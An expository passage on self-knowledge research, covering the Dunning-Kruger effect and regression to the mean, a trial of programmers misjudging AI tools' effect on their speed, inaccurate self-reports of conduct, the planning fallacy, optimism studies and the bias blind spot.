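The other studies used tests with right answers. The table compares students' actual percentile rank on each test with the rank they thought they had.

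| Test | Students | Bottom quarter: actual | Bottom quarter: believed | Top quarter: actual | Top quarter: believed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law school logic questions | 45 | 12 | 62 | 86 | 68 |
| Grammar | 84 | 10 | 61 | 89 | 70 |
| Card puzzles in logic | 140 | 13 | 53 | 90 | 79 |

The bottom quarter overestimated their scores as well as their ranks. On average, they thought they had solved 5.5 of the 10 card puzzles but had solved only 0.3. On every test in the table, they still ranked themselves lower than the top students ranked themselves, contrary to some popular accounts.

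The top quarter ranked themselves too low. Kruger and Dunning argued that good students know how they did but assume that others found the test just as easy. To check this, they invited the top and bottom quarters from the grammar study back to mark five other students' papers. The top group then raised their estimates of their own rank, while the bottom group did not lower theirs. The bottom group also marked less accurately. The grades they gave had an average correlation of 0.37 with the true scores, compared with 0.66 for the top group.

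Kruger and Dunning did not claim that the dual burden affects every skill. It should appear only where knowing what a good performance is and producing one are much the same thing, and where people know enough to come up with an answer. A basketball coach may understand the game well and still know that he can't dunk, because dunking takes more than knowledge. People who can't translate Slovenian proverbs know that they can't, because they don't know enough to attempt an answer.

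### How much a weak correlation explains

The pattern in the table would appear even if everyone had the same insight into their own ability. When two measures are imperfectly correlated, people who are extreme on one tend to be less extreme on the other, which statisticians call regression to the mean. So people with very low or very high scores will, on average, have self-estimates closer to the middle.

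The figure of 0.29 is enough to show how large the effect should be. Measure ability and self-estimates in standard deviations from the average, and suppose that both follow bell curves. The truth and bias model then gives the average self-estimate of people with a given score:

S = d + 0.29z

where z is the score and d, as before, is the bias. The bottom quarter have an average score of -1.27. If d is zero, their average self-estimate is 0.29 × -1.27, or -0.37, which is the 36th percentile. They appear to overrate themselves badly although nobody in the model is biased. If everyone also shifts their estimate up by 0.4 standard deviations, the bottom quarter's average becomes 0.03, or the 51st percentile.

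| | Bottom quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Top quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, in standard deviations | -1.27 | -0.32 | 0.32 | 1.27 |
| Average score as a percentile | 10 | 37 | 63 | 90 |
| Self-estimate with no bias | 36 | 46 | 54 | 64 |
| Self-estimate with everyone biased upwards by 0.4 | 51 | 62 | 69 | 78 |

The last row looks much like Kruger and Dunning's results, yet the model contains no special blindness among the unskilled. Everyone has the same weak insight and the same mildly flattering bias. (Kruger and Dunning averaged the percentiles that students stated, instead of converting an average into a percentile. Calculated in their way, the bottom and top figures are about 51 and 71.)

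Kruger and Dunning anticipated this objection. They agreed that regression "virtually guarantees" some overestimation at the bottom, but argued that regression alone would make the top group's error just as large, whereas the bottom group's was nearly four times larger. Their argument works against regression alone, but fails if people also have a shared tendency to overrate themselves, because that bias adds to the error at the bottom and cancels part of the error at the top. In the table, the bottom quarter end up 41 points too high and the top quarter only 12 points too low.

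Simulations by the website ClearerThinking support the same conclusion. According to *You're probably overestimating how well you understand*, the simulations could typically reproduce the patterns in real studies from two assumptions, one of which was that people place themselves closer to the average than they really are. This may be reasonable, because a person with no idea how good she is should guess that she is about average. If she is one of the worst, that guess will be far off.

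Magnus and Peresetsky (2022) argue in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect* that the limits of the scale add to the effect. Nobody can score below zero, so students who solved none of the card puzzles could not underestimate their scores.

The overestimation is still real. A surgeon in the bottom quarter who believes she is average is wrong about something important, whatever the reason. But regression to the mean undermines Kruger and Dunning's explanation, because their graph could reflect either a special failing of the unskilled or poor self-knowledge in everybody.

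Some of the apparent error, however, may be noise in the test. A good student who has a bad day lands in the bottom quarter, and her sensible opinion of herself looks inflated. Robert McIntosh and Sergio Della Sala called the cause "double-dipping", according to a reply in The Psychologist. Researchers use one score both to decide who is unskilled and to measure how far people's self-estimates are wrong, so bad luck on the test affects both.

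### Are the unskilled especially blind?

Kruger and Dunning's best evidence for the dual burden came from teaching people. In the card puzzles from their last study, students saw four cards, such as A, 7, B and 4, and a rule, such as "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an odd number on the other", and had to say which cards they needed to turn over to test the rule. The answer is A and 4, because only a card with a vowel on one side and an even number on the other would break the rule. A student who answers A and 7 has misunderstood what would break the rule, and checking her work won't help, since she will make the same mistake again.

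After the test, half of the students spent about ten minutes learning how to solve such puzzles. They then looked back at their answers. Among the bottom quarter, those who had the lesson lowered their estimated score from 5.3 to 1.0 and their estimated rank on the test from the 51st percentile to the 32nd. Those who did an unrelated task kept their estimated rank at the 55th percentile and raised their estimated score from 5.8 to 6.3.

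Regression can't explain that difference, because participants were randomly assigned to get the lesson or not. The study shows that people can miss their mistakes in logic because they don't know its rules, but it leaves open how much of the overestimation in other areas has this cause. Card puzzles suit the theory unusually well, since one misunderstanding can make every answer wrong without any of them seeming mistaken.

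Ehrlinger, Johnson and colleagues (2008), in *Why the Unskilled Are Unaware*, a follow-up that included both original researchers, found that poor performers also overestimated themselves outside the laboratory and when they stood to gain from being accurate. These results make boasting an unlikely explanation, but regression to the mean would still occur among people trying to judge themselves accurately.

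In 2020, Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski proposed two signs of poorer insight among less intelligent people that regression to the mean wouldn't create. Their self-estimates should be more scattered around the trend, and the trend should curve. Hiller's *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski* (2023) reports that in the pair's sample of 929 people, the correlation between intelligence and the size of the scatter was close to zero (-0.05), and the trend was straight.

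Hiller doubts the result because of how the researchers measured self-estimates. Participants marked one of 25 boxes to show how intelligent they were compared with other people, and the researchers converted the boxes into IQ scores in equal steps from 40 to 160. Box 20 became an IQ of 135, which only one person in a hundred exceeds. Hiller thinks someone who marks box 20 more likely means that she is brighter than about 80 per cent of people, which would be an IQ of about 112. On that reading, equal steps exaggerate the errors of people who rate themselves highly, and could hide a real difference between the top and the bottom. Hiller did not reanalyse the data and admits that his reading of the boxes is an assumption, so his objection weakens the evidence against a special deficit but does not show that one exists.

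Two other studies tested the explanation more directly and reached different answers. Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths built a model of how a reasonable person would estimate her own score (*A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, 2021). She starts with a belief about her ability and adjusts it according to how many answers she thinks she got right. The model can produce the famous graph in two ways. People may rely on their prior beliefs, or low performers may be worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. The researchers compared these possibilities in a large replication of the original studies, and the results favoured a model in which low performers were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

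*Skill and self-knowledge*, published in 2022, found evidence against the dual burden, the idea that less skilled people overestimate themselves because they are also worse at judging their own answers. Participants solved puzzles by completing patterns of figures. The researchers measured skill with one set of puzzles and the error in people's estimates with another, to avoid using the same results for both. Less skilled people still overestimated themselves more, with a correlation between skill and error of -0.57 for estimates of rank and -0.43 for estimates of score. The researchers then separated the effect of performance from that of people's ability to judge their answers. Performance accounted for nearly all of the pattern, while the ability to judge answers had either a negligible effect or a slight one in the opposite direction.

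Using separate puzzles removes the regression to the mean caused by a noisy test, but not that caused by noisy self-estimates. The remaining correlations therefore confirm that unskilled people overrate themselves, but do not support the theory that they are especially unaware of their lack of skill. In 2024, *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity* extended the doubts about this theory to people's opinions of their own creativity.

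The type of test may explain part of the disagreement. Grammar and logic have rules that people can misapply with complete confidence, whereas people who haven't found the pattern in a puzzle often know they haven't. If so, the dual burden is real for some kinds of knowledge but adds little for others. Regression to the mean and a shared flattering bias still explain most of the famous graph.

### Programmers who thought they were working faster

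People also have to judge what affects their performance, which is harder than judging the performance itself. A programmer can measure how long a task took with a new tool, but not how long the same task would have taken without it.

In a randomised trial, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that experienced programmers misjudged how AI tools affected their speed (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). Sixteen programmers completed 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years, with AI tools randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. Beforehand, they predicted that the tools would cut their time by 24 per cent. Afterwards, they believed that the tools had cut it by 20 per cent. In fact, tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed.

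With so few programmers, the size of the slowdown is uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 2 to 39 per cent longer. But the whole interval is far from a 20 per cent saving, so the evidence that the programmers misjudged the effect is stronger than the evidence of how much they slowed down.

Outsiders made the same mistake. Economists predicted that AI would cut the time by 39 per cent, and machine learning specialists predicted 38 per cent. As in Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, participants and outsiders shared a plausible but wrong theory. The programmers' estimate was somewhat closer to the truth, but doing the work had barely changed their initial opinion. They did each task only once, either with AI or without it, much as each shopper saw the stockings in only one order.

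The trial is weak evidence of how much AI helps programmers now, because the tools have improved greatly since early 2025. METR began a larger study later that year and described the results in *We Are Changing Our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Programmers who had taken part in the first trial now finished tasks an estimated 18 per cent faster with AI, and new recruits 4 per cent faster. Both confidence intervals included zero. METR considered the figures unreliable and thought the true speed-up was probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the programmers said they had held back some tasks to avoid having to do them without it.

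If programmers held back the tasks on which AI helps most, the follow-up study underestimated the speed-up. But they chose those tasks by judging where AI saves them time, and programmers' judgement of this was badly wrong in the 2025 trial. The follow-up can't show whether that judgement has improved, because programmers left out the tasks that would best test it.

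## Do people do what they say they did, and what they say they will do?

Claims about past conduct are often easier to check than claims about how fast the programmers in METR's trial would have worked without AI, because many actions leave a record, such as an email reply or an entry in a voting register.

### What the ethics professors claimed

In 2009, Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed 573 professors in five American states. Of these, 198 specialised in ethics, 208 in other areas of philosophy and 167 in other subjects. The professors first rated how good or bad various actions were, then answered questions about their own conduct. Schwitzgebel and Rust reported the results in a manuscript, *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2011), and a journal article, *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014). They found little evidence that ethicists behaved better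 than the other professors or described their own behaviour more accurately.

About half of the professors claimed to answer every email from a student, and 84 per cent claimed to answer at least 95 per cent. Over almost a year, the researchers had sent them up to three emails that looked like students' queries about things like office hours. Of the 122 professors who said they answered everything and had received all three messages at an address known to work, only 31 per cent had replied to all three, while 39 per cent had replied to two, 25 per cent to one and 4 per cent to none. Chance can't explain the shortfall, since someone who answers 95 per cent of her emails would answer all three about 86 per cent of the time.

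Across the sample, the correlation between professors' claimed and actual replies to emails was 0.14, so the claims accounted for only 2 per cent of the variation in behaviour. The correlation was 0.26 for professors outside philosophy, 0.13 for ethicists and 0.06 for other philosophers. The professors' moral views predicted their behaviour no better than their claims did. Those who thought it bad not to answer students replied to 63 per cent of the test emails, and the rest replied to 61 per cent. *The Behavior of Ethicists* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014) reports that in the full email experiment, which included professors who never returned the survey, ethicists answered 62 per cent of the messages, other philosophers 59 per cent and the remaining professors 58 per cent.

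The correlation of 0.14 probably understates how well the professors knew themselves. Three emails are a crude measure of a habit, and most of the claims were near the top of the scale, where the lack of variation tends to lower a correlation. Some professors also said later that they had taken "student" to mean a student whose name they recognised, so they could have ignored all three messages and still answered truthfully.

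Membership of the American Philosophical Association leaves less room for interpretation. Among the philosophers, 78 per cent said they were paying members of their main academic society, but only 68 per cent were on the association's list. Of those not on the list, 44 per cent of the ethicists and 39 per cent of the other philosophers claimed to be members.

Where there was no record to check answers against, Schwitzgebel and Rust asked both a vague question and a specific one. People can easily underestimate how many meals a week include meat, but it is harder to misreport last night's dinner. Of the professors who said they ate beef, pork or other mammal meat at one meal a week, 21 per cent said they had eaten it the evening before. If their weekly estimates were accurate, the share should have been about one in seven, or 14 per cent, even if they ate meat only in the evenings.

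Some errors were unflattering. Professors with complete voting records said they had voted in an average of 9.2 elections since 2000, but the records showed 10.6. They had probably forgotten some local elections. The professors also didn't seem to exaggerate how often they spoke to their mothers.

Only 2 to 4 per cent of each group admitted to a dishonest answer anywhere in the survey. Philosophers who gave two or more suspicious answers condemned survey dishonesty more strongly than the others did. They may have been hypocrites, or they may have believed what they wrote.

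### Who was in church?

For decades, about 40 per cent of Americans told pollsters that they had been to a church or synagogue in the past seven days. In 1993, Kirk Hadaway, Penny Marler and Mark Chaves compared such claims with attendance at Protestant churches in one Ohio county and Catholic churches in 18 dioceses. They counted heads at services and in car parks and checked with pastors, according to Religion in the News. *Did You Really Go To Church This Week?* (Hadaway and Marler, 1998) reports that about 20 per cent of Protestants attended in a given week, while 40 per cent claimed to. Among Catholics, 28 per cent attended and 50 per cent claimed to. *More Evidence on U.S. Catholic Church Attendance* (Chaves and Cavendish, 1994) extended the Catholic figures to 48 dioceses and found that 26.7 per cent attended.

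To turn a head count into an attendance rate, researchers must also know how many Catholics and Protestants live nearby. Religion News Service (1998) reported objections that the count had missed worshippers in places such as hospital chapels and college campuses, and that the researchers had overestimated the Catholic population. The researchers denied overestimating it. The sociologist Robert Woodberry argued that polls reach too many churchgoers, because they are easier to find at home and more willing to answer questions. If he is right, part of the gap comes from who answers the poll rather than from false answers. But he still estimated weekly attendance at about 29 per cent, well below 40 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Researchers Challenge Data on Churchgoing*.

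In the working paper *Religious Worship Attendance in America*, Pope (2024) used location data from 2.1 million smartphones, instead of polls or head counts, to measure attendance over 47 weeks in 2019 and early 2020. Pope counted people as weekly attenders if they visited a place of worship on its religion's main day of worship in at least 36 of those weeks.

| Attendance | Claimed in a survey | Found in phone data |
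|---|---|---|
| At least once a year | 46% | 73% |
| At least once a month | 30% | 21% |
| Every week | 22% | 5% |

The difference in the top row is probably due to what was counted rather than to modesty. Survey respondents were told to leave out weddings and funerals, but the phone data couldn't separate these from ordinary services. The 5 per cent is compatible with the head counts because it covers only people who habitually attend every week. Someone who goes every other Sunday is included in some head counts but not in the 5 per cent.

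Phones left at home would make the figure too low, as would congregations that meet in schools or parks. In a survey Pope ran, 87 per cent of worshippers said they always or almost always took their phones with them, but this is also a self-report. In a reply to critics, *Response from Devin Pope, on religious attendance* (2024), he conceded that his respondents weren't nationally representative. When he counted visits on any day of the week, including trips to preschools in church buildings, the share of weekly attenders rose only to 9 per cent. The phone data would have to miss most weekly worshippers to account for the whole gap with self-reported attendance.

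None of these methods shows which individuals gave false answers. Hadaway and Marler describe a study that did identify them, at a large evangelical church in the American South. Most of the members who wrongly said they had attended that week also said they normally went every week. Those who went no more than once a month accurately reported that they had stayed away.

### Forgetting, pretending and believing

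People can misreport their past conduct because they remember it poorly, because they want to look good to others (impression management), or because they sincerely hold a flattering belief about what they did. Poor memory should produce both flattering and unflattering errors, unless people forget some kinds of event more easily than others, and they do seem to forget their own selfish acts more easily. Anonymity should reduce impression management but not sincere flattering beliefs. Those beliefs should be most common among people who see themselves as the kind of person who does the thing in question.

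Errors about phone and internet use look mostly like poor memory. Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021) pooled studies that had measured people's use of digital media by both self-report and device logs, and found an average correlation of 0.38 between the two. The average report came within 5 per cent of the average log in only three of 49 comparisons. People overestimated their use in half of the other 46 and underestimated it in the rest. On average, reported use was 21 per cent higher than logged use, but the confidence interval ran from 6 per cent lower to 54 per cent higher. People pick up their phones briefly, many times a day and often while doing something else, so they have few distinct occasions to remember. Some of the error may also come from the logs, since some count apps running in the background as use.

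People overstate their exercise much more clearly. Jared Tucker, Gregory Welk and Nicholas Beyler (2011) analysed an American health survey in which people answered questions and also wore an accelerometer, a device that records movement. Based on their answers, 62 per cent of adults met the national guidelines for physical activity, but fewer than 10 per cent did according to the accelerometer. Much of that gap may not be error in the self-reports, because a device worn on the hip misses most of the effort of cycling or lifting weights, and a person who spends an hour at the gym naturally reports an hour, including the rests. A 2008 review by Stephanie Prince and colleagues, which covered many more ways of measuring activity, found an average correlation of 0.37 between self-reports and direct measures. Self-reports were too high in some studies and too low in others.

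Voting is a better test, because a person either voted or didn't. The American National Election Study of 2012 overestimated turnout by at least 13 percentage points in its face-to-face interviews. Simon Jackman and Bradley Spahn (2019) matched the participants to voting registers and found that false claims accounted for about six of the 13 points. Another four arose because voters were more willing to take part in the survey, and the other three because the interviews before the election had prompted some people to vote. Comparing a survey with an official total can therefore make false claims seem about twice as common as they are.

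An item-count question lets researchers estimate how many people have done something without anyone having to say whether they did. Suppose 1,000 people see a list of four activities and say only how many they have done. Another 1,000 see the same list with "voted in the last election" added. If the first group averages 2.1 and the second 2.7, about 60 per cent of the second group voted. Allyson Holbrook and Jon Krosnick tried this in *Social Desirability Bias in Voter Turnout Reports* (2010). On the telephone, the item count gave a lower turnout than a direct question, so some people had apparently been lying to the interviewer. Online, it made no difference. With no interviewer to impress, people who still claimed a vote they hadn't cast had less reason to lie. People also overreport churchgoing and exercise in web surveys.

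In a time diary, people go through the previous day activity by activity, without being asked about the conduct that interests the researchers. In the United States, church attendance rates from diaries have been 10 to 18 percentage points lower than those from direct questions. Canada's 2005 General Social Survey included both measures, which Brenner (2012) used in *Identity as a Determinant of the Overreporting of Church Attendance in Canada*. When the same people answer the question and fill in the diary, a gap between the two can't come from polls reaching too many churchgoers, which was Woodberry's explanation. In a similar experiment on exercise, people sent text messages about their main activities for five days. Their reports were unbiased when the instructions didn't mention exercise, but mentioning it seems to have changed what people did.

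Diaries work partly because respondents don't have to say what they are like. In *Americans exaggerate reports of church attendance, UM study reveals*, Brenner suggests that churchgoers hear the usual question as "Am I the type of person who would attend church?" Hadaway and Marler report that about 21 per cent of Britons claimed weekly attendance when pollsters used the American question, but only 14 per cent did when they could pick churchgoing from a list of weekend activities that also included watching television and taking a walk. The true figure was about 10 per cent.

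This explanation fits the evangelical church, where the false reports came mainly from regulars, but it makes it hard to tell pretending from believing. One active church member told Hadaway and Marler that she would say yes to the pollster even if she had missed that week, and wouldn't consider it a lie, because a no would misrepresent her. She would know she had missed church but, like Swati, the imaginary shopper who took a question about causes as a request for a justification, she would be answering a different question from the one asked. Other regulars may report what they usually do without checking their memories. A diary would correct both kinds of false answer, but it wouldn't show whether the person had known the answer was false.

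### Predicting one's own good deeds

Predicting one's own behaviour does not directly involve memory. In *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"*, Nicholas Epley and David Dunning (2000) asked Cornell University students whether they would buy a daffodil at a coming charity sale, and how many of their fellow students would. In another study, students predicted how much of a $5 payment they and others would give to charity. A separate group actually received the money and the chance to donate.

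| | Prediction for oneself | Prediction for others | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought a daffodil | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Average donation from $5 | $2.44 | $1.83 | $1.53 |

Studies of moral self-ratings do not show whether people overrate themselves or underrate everyone else. In the daffodil study, students somewhat overestimated how likely other people were to buy flowers, but they overestimated their own likelihood by about three times as much.

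Some of them may just have wanted to sound kind, since a prediction didn't commit them to anything. But Epley and Dunning also found that when participants learned what others had actually done, they used the information to predict other people's behaviour and largely ignored it when predicting their own. They seem to have treated their own good intentions as better evidence than other people's actual behaviour, even though those people had presumably had good intentions too.

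Those intentions do predict behaviour to some extent. In later experiments, reported in *The Mixed Blessings of Self-Knowledge in Behavioral Prediction* (2006), Epley and Dunning found that people's predictions about themselves were more biased than their peers' predictions about them, but correlated better with what each person did. As in the Leeds office, the people who expected to be most generous tended to be the most generous, though less generous than they had expected.

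### Predicting when the work will be done

People tend to expect a task to take less time than it does, even when similar tasks have overrun before. This tendency is called the planning fallacy. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 students who were finishing honours theses to predict when they would submit them.

| | Average number of days |
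|---|---|
| If everything went as well as possible | 27.4 |
| Best guess | 33.9 |
| If everything went as badly as possible | 48.6 |
| Actual time | 55.5 |

Only about 30 per cent finished by the date they had thought most likely, and fewer than half finished by the date they had predicted if everything went wrong. A wish to look efficient hardly explains the second result, because the researchers had asked for a pessimistic date.

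In further experiments, students thought aloud while making such predictions. They mostly described how they would do the work and seldom mentioned how long earlier work had taken. When they did recall missed deadlines, they blamed one-off causes, such as a broken computer. Each excuse may have been true, but someone who is delayed for a different reason every time should expect another delay. The optimistic bias disappeared when students had to connect their past experience to a specific plan for the current task. Observers who predicted other students' completion times made more use of past experience and overestimated how long the work would take.

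In a 2012 review, Torleif Halkjelsvik and Magne Jørgensen found that people tend to underestimate how long large tasks will take but overestimate small ones. People would produce this pattern if they moved uncertain estimates towards the middle, as they did with their scores on Moore and Healy's quizzes. That can't fully explain the underestimates for the theses, because the bias went away when students used their own past experience.

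### Do people expect too much good luck?

In *Unrealistic Optimism About Future Life Events* (1980), Neil Weinstein asked 258 students how their chances of experiencing 42 events compared with their classmates' chances. On average, they rated themselves about 15 per cent more likely than others to experience good events, such as owning a home, and 20 per cent less likely to experience bad ones, such as a drinking problem. Weinstein reasoned that if everyone judged correctly, these differences would average zero. Hundreds of later studies relied on the same reasoning.

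Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn (2011), in *Unrealistic Optimism About Future Life Events: A Cautionary Note*, showed that it can fail for people who have no bias. Suppose 20 people in a group of 100 smoke, and a disease will strike 20 per cent of the smokers and 5 per cent of the others, so the average risk is 8 per cent. Everyone knows these figures and rates their own risk on a common type of scale, from -3 ("much less likely than average") to +3 ("much more likely"), where each step stands for three percentage points.

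| | Non-smokers | Smokers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 80 | 20 |
| True risk | 5% | 20% |
| Difference from the average, in points | -3 | +12 |
| Accurate answer | -1 | +4 |
| Highest answer available | +3 | +3 |

The accurate answers would average zero. But the scale stops at +3, so the average comes out at -0.2 and the group looks optimistic.

Small samples add to the problem. If one person in 50 will get a disease, a random sample of 25 has about a 60 per cent chance of containing nobody who will, in which case everyone in it could truthfully claim a below-average risk. People also tend to overestimate how common rare misfortunes are, so someone with sound evidence about her own risk will often reasonably conclude that she is safer than average.

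All three effects depend on how common an event is, not on whether it is welcome, so they should make people look pessimistic about rare good events and common bad ones. Justin Kruger and Jeremy Burrus found this pattern in *Egocentrism and Focalism in Unrealistic Optimism (and Pessimism)* (2004). Most of the research had used rare misfortunes, for which optimism and the statistical effects predict the same answers. Harris and Hahn showed that this evidence can't establish that people are optimistic, though they didn't show that people are realistic about their futures.

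In *How Unrealistic Optimism Is Maintained in the Face of Reality* (2011), Tali Sharot, Christoph Korn and Raymond Dolan asked people to estimate their own risk of 80 misfortunes, told them how often each one happens to people in similar circumstances, and asked again. People changed their estimates more after good news (a true rate lower than their estimate) than after bad news (a higher one). Learning more from good news than from bad could keep people optimistic however much they are told.

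Punit Shah, Harris, Hahn and others objected in *A Pessimistic View of Optimistic Belief Updating* (2016) that the method produces the same asymmetry in simulated people who reason perfectly. One reason is that the method can class good news as bad. Suppose Elena thinks the average person has a 20 per cent chance of being burgled and that she has a 10 per cent chance, because she lives on the top floor. An experimenter tells her the average is really 15 per cent. Since 15 is more than 10, the method classes this as bad news, which should raise her estimate. But burglary is rarer than she thought, so she should lower her estimate. If she does, she will look as if she has refused to learn from bad news.

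Shah and colleagues also tested people on good events and found no general preference for good news. Neil Garrett and Sharot replied in 2017 that the bias remained after they corrected for the problems they saw in those experiments. Jason Burton, Harris, Shah and Hahn then applied the method to events that are neither good nor bad and found the same asymmetry (*Optimism Where There Is None*, 2022). People may still learn more readily from good news, but the method can't be relied on to show it, because it produces the asymmetry even when there is no good news.

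A study can avoid these problems by comparing each person's forecast with what later happens, as Buehler, Griffin and Ross did with the theses. For divorce or heart disease, that could take decades.

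## Do other people know us better than we know ourselves?

Most people believe they are the best judges of how they behave. *Knowing Me, Knowing You* (Vazire and Mehl, 2008) reports a survey in which people expected a person's own account to be more accurate than those of close friends and relatives for nearly every everyday behaviour. The experiments on choosing homes support this belief to some extent, since participants explained their choices better than observers who had seen every choice. But those observers were strangers, whereas a close friend may have years of evidence.

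Simine Vazire and Matthias Mehl tested the belief with 79 people, who wore a small recorder for four days. It recorded for 30 seconds every twelve and a half minutes. Research assistants listened to the recordings, about 300 per person, and noted what each person was doing. The participants had already rated how much they did each of 20 things compared with the average person. Their friends, parents and partners rated them too.

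| Behaviour | Correlation with self-ratings | Correlation with friends' and relatives' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Arguing | 0.28 | -0.05 |
| Watching television | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| Talking on the phone | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Spending time with others | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| Attending class | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| Talking one-on-one | -0.06 | 0.25 |
| Average of all 20 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

On average, people were no better than their friends and relatives at judging how they behaved, and neither group was very accurate. A correlation of 0.26 accounts for only 7 per cent of the variation in behaviour, although four days of short recordings are a rough measure of anyone's habits. Averaging several people's ratings cancels some of their individual errors, but a single friend's ratings still had an average correlation of 0.23 with behaviour.

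The results for individual behaviours are less certain than the overall tie. Self-ratings and others' ratings differed significantly in accuracy for only three of the 20 behaviours (arguing, attending class and talking one-on-one), and chance alone would produce about one such difference. The assistants heard arguing in 0.2 per cent of the recordings, or less than one recording per person on average.

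In three earlier laboratory studies that Vazire and Mehl review, ratings by other people did better than self-ratings. In one, people who had worked together on a management task rated their own and each other's performance. Their ratings of each other had an average correlation of 0.84 with psychologists' ratings, compared with 0.58 for their self-ratings. But the psychologists were outsiders too, and may have noticed the same things as the other participants. Studies that checked ratings against people's own later reports had the opposite bias, in favour of self-ratings.

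### Which traits can other people judge better?

In *Who Knows What About a Person?*, Vazire (2010) proposed a model that predicts whether people or those who know them will judge a trait more accurately, based on how easily others can see the trait and how much praise or blame it carries. People should be better judges of their own anxiety, because they can hide it from their friends. Friends should be better judges of intelligence, because people have too much at stake to assess their own calmly. In the National Humanities Center's *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010), Vazire also predicted that people who know someone well would be better judges of that person's visible behaviour, such as assertiveness.

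To test the model, Vazire had 165 people rate themselves and collected ratings of each from four friends and up to four strangers. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Others may know us better than we know ourselves, study finds* (2010), the participants then did laboratory tasks, including an IQ test and a leaderless group discussion that showed who took charge. To provoke anxiety, a stern experimenter had participants give a speech about what they liked and disliked about their bodies. Coders then looked for nervous movements in videos of the speeches.

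| Traits | Type of trait | Who was more accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety, self-esteem | Hard to see | Self |
| Talkativeness, assertiveness | Easy to see | Neither |
| Intelligence, creativity | Highly evaluative | Friends |

The results fit the predictions about hidden and evaluative traits, but friends had no advantage on visible behaviour. Even strangers judged extraversion about as well as the participants and their friends did. The self-esteem result only weakly supports the model because, as W. W. Norton's *Personality Data* points out, someone who thinks she has high self-esteem has it.

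Vazire, in *Knowing Others and Being Known*, reports that friends judged people's intelligence better than people judged their own, even though the friends' ratings were often higher. Friends gave the highest ratings to those who really were the most intelligent. Their ratings resembled those in the Leeds office, which were too high but in the right order. Self-ratings were more like York's, with some people rating themselves too high and others too low.

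Vazire found that self-ratings on traits such as intelligence had almost no relationship to reality. That is hard to reconcile with the correlation of 0.33 that Zell and Krizan reported between self-rated and measured intelligence. If people usually know more about their own intelligence than Vazire's participants did, friends' advantage in judging it may usually be smaller than her study suggests.

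Later studies support the idea that different people know different things about a person, but they don't always fit the model's predictions. Neubauer, Pribil and colleagues (2018), in *The self–other knowledge asymmetry in cognitive intelligence, emotional intelligence, and creativity*, gave ability tests to 233 14-year-olds and 215 18-year-olds. In the younger group, only peers could judge verbal intelligence with any accuracy, as the model would suggest. But both the teenagers and their peers had some insight into creativity, which Vazire had found that friends judged better than people themselves did. Peers may still have been somewhat more accurate in this study too.

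*Believing in one's abilities*, which summarises this study and others by the same group, reports a result that fits the model less well. People mostly knew more than others did about their own interpersonal ability, even though skill with people is both visible and highly valued. Beer and Vazire (2017) recorded 87 people over two days for *Evaluating the predictive validity of personality trait judgments*. Self-ratings and acquaintances' ratings both predicted behaviour on most of the main personality traits, but only modestly.

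People and their friends may also disagree because they mean different things by the same word. In Vazire's example, Laura calls herself shy but her friends say she isn't. She probably talks a lot at parties while worrying about what everyone thinks of her. Laura is describing how she feels and her friends are describing what she does, so both can be right.

### The bias blind spot

People find bias especially hard to see in themselves. In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) gave Stanford students descriptions of eight biases, such as taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances. The students rated how prone they and other people were to each bias, from 1 ("not at all") to 9 ("strongly").

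| What the students rated | Themselves | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Eight biases, compared with the average American (24 students) | 5.31 | 6.75 |
| The same eight, compared with their classmates (30 students) | 5.05 | 5.85 |
| Procrastination, fear of public speaking and the planning fallacy, compared with their classmates (the same 30) | 5.68 | 5.05 |

The students claimed to be less biased than others, but they did not claim to procrastinate less. If anything, they thought they were worse, though chance could explain that difference. If they simply wanted to look good, we would expect them to deny all these faults. Pronin and colleagues suggest that people admit the faults they can't help noticing. A procrastinator knows that she hasn't started her essay, but people rarely notice when they take too much credit.

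A survey of 76 travellers at San Francisco airport partly supported this explanation. They said they were less prone than other travellers to biases that are hard to notice in oneself, but not to biases that are easy to notice. However, the hard-to-notice biases also tended to be more embarrassing, so pride may explain some of the difference.

In another study, most people did not admit to a bias even after being told about it. First, 79 of 91 students rated themselves as better than the average Stanford student across six traits. They then read a description of the better-than-average effect and said how an objective measure would rate them. Of the 79, 24 per cent thought they had overrated themselves, 63 per cent called their ratings accurate and 13 per cent thought they had been too modest. Some of them were presumably right, but if only half of the 91 were really better than the typical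 student, at least 15 of the 60 who did not think they had overrated themselves were wrong.

In the last experiment, 20 pairs of students took a fake test of social intelligence, and the experimenter randomly told one member of each pair that they had done well and the other that they had done badly. In 15 pairs, the student told they had done well considered the test more valid than their partner did. Students in these pairs rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how much each person's score had influenced that person's opinion of the test. They gave their partners an average of 4.30 and themselves 3.57. Nearly all of this gap came from students told they had done well; those told they had done badly thought they had been about as biased as their partners.

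### Why looking harder doesn't help

Pronin (2007) argues that people rely too much on introspection when they judge their own bias, an error called the introspection illusion. Someone who wonders whether she is biased searches her thoughts, finds no sign of it and concludes that she is fair. But bias usually works without people noticing, so a biased person would probably find nothing either.

Suppose 60 of 100 managers favour applicants who resemble them. When all 100 search their thoughts for favouritism, 90 per cent of the biased managers and 95 per cent of the fair ones find none. That makes 54 biased managers and 38 fair ones who find nothing. A manager in this group has a 59 per cent chance of being biased, barely less than the 60 per cent chance before she searched. Searching harder will help only if it uncovers more of the real favouritism.

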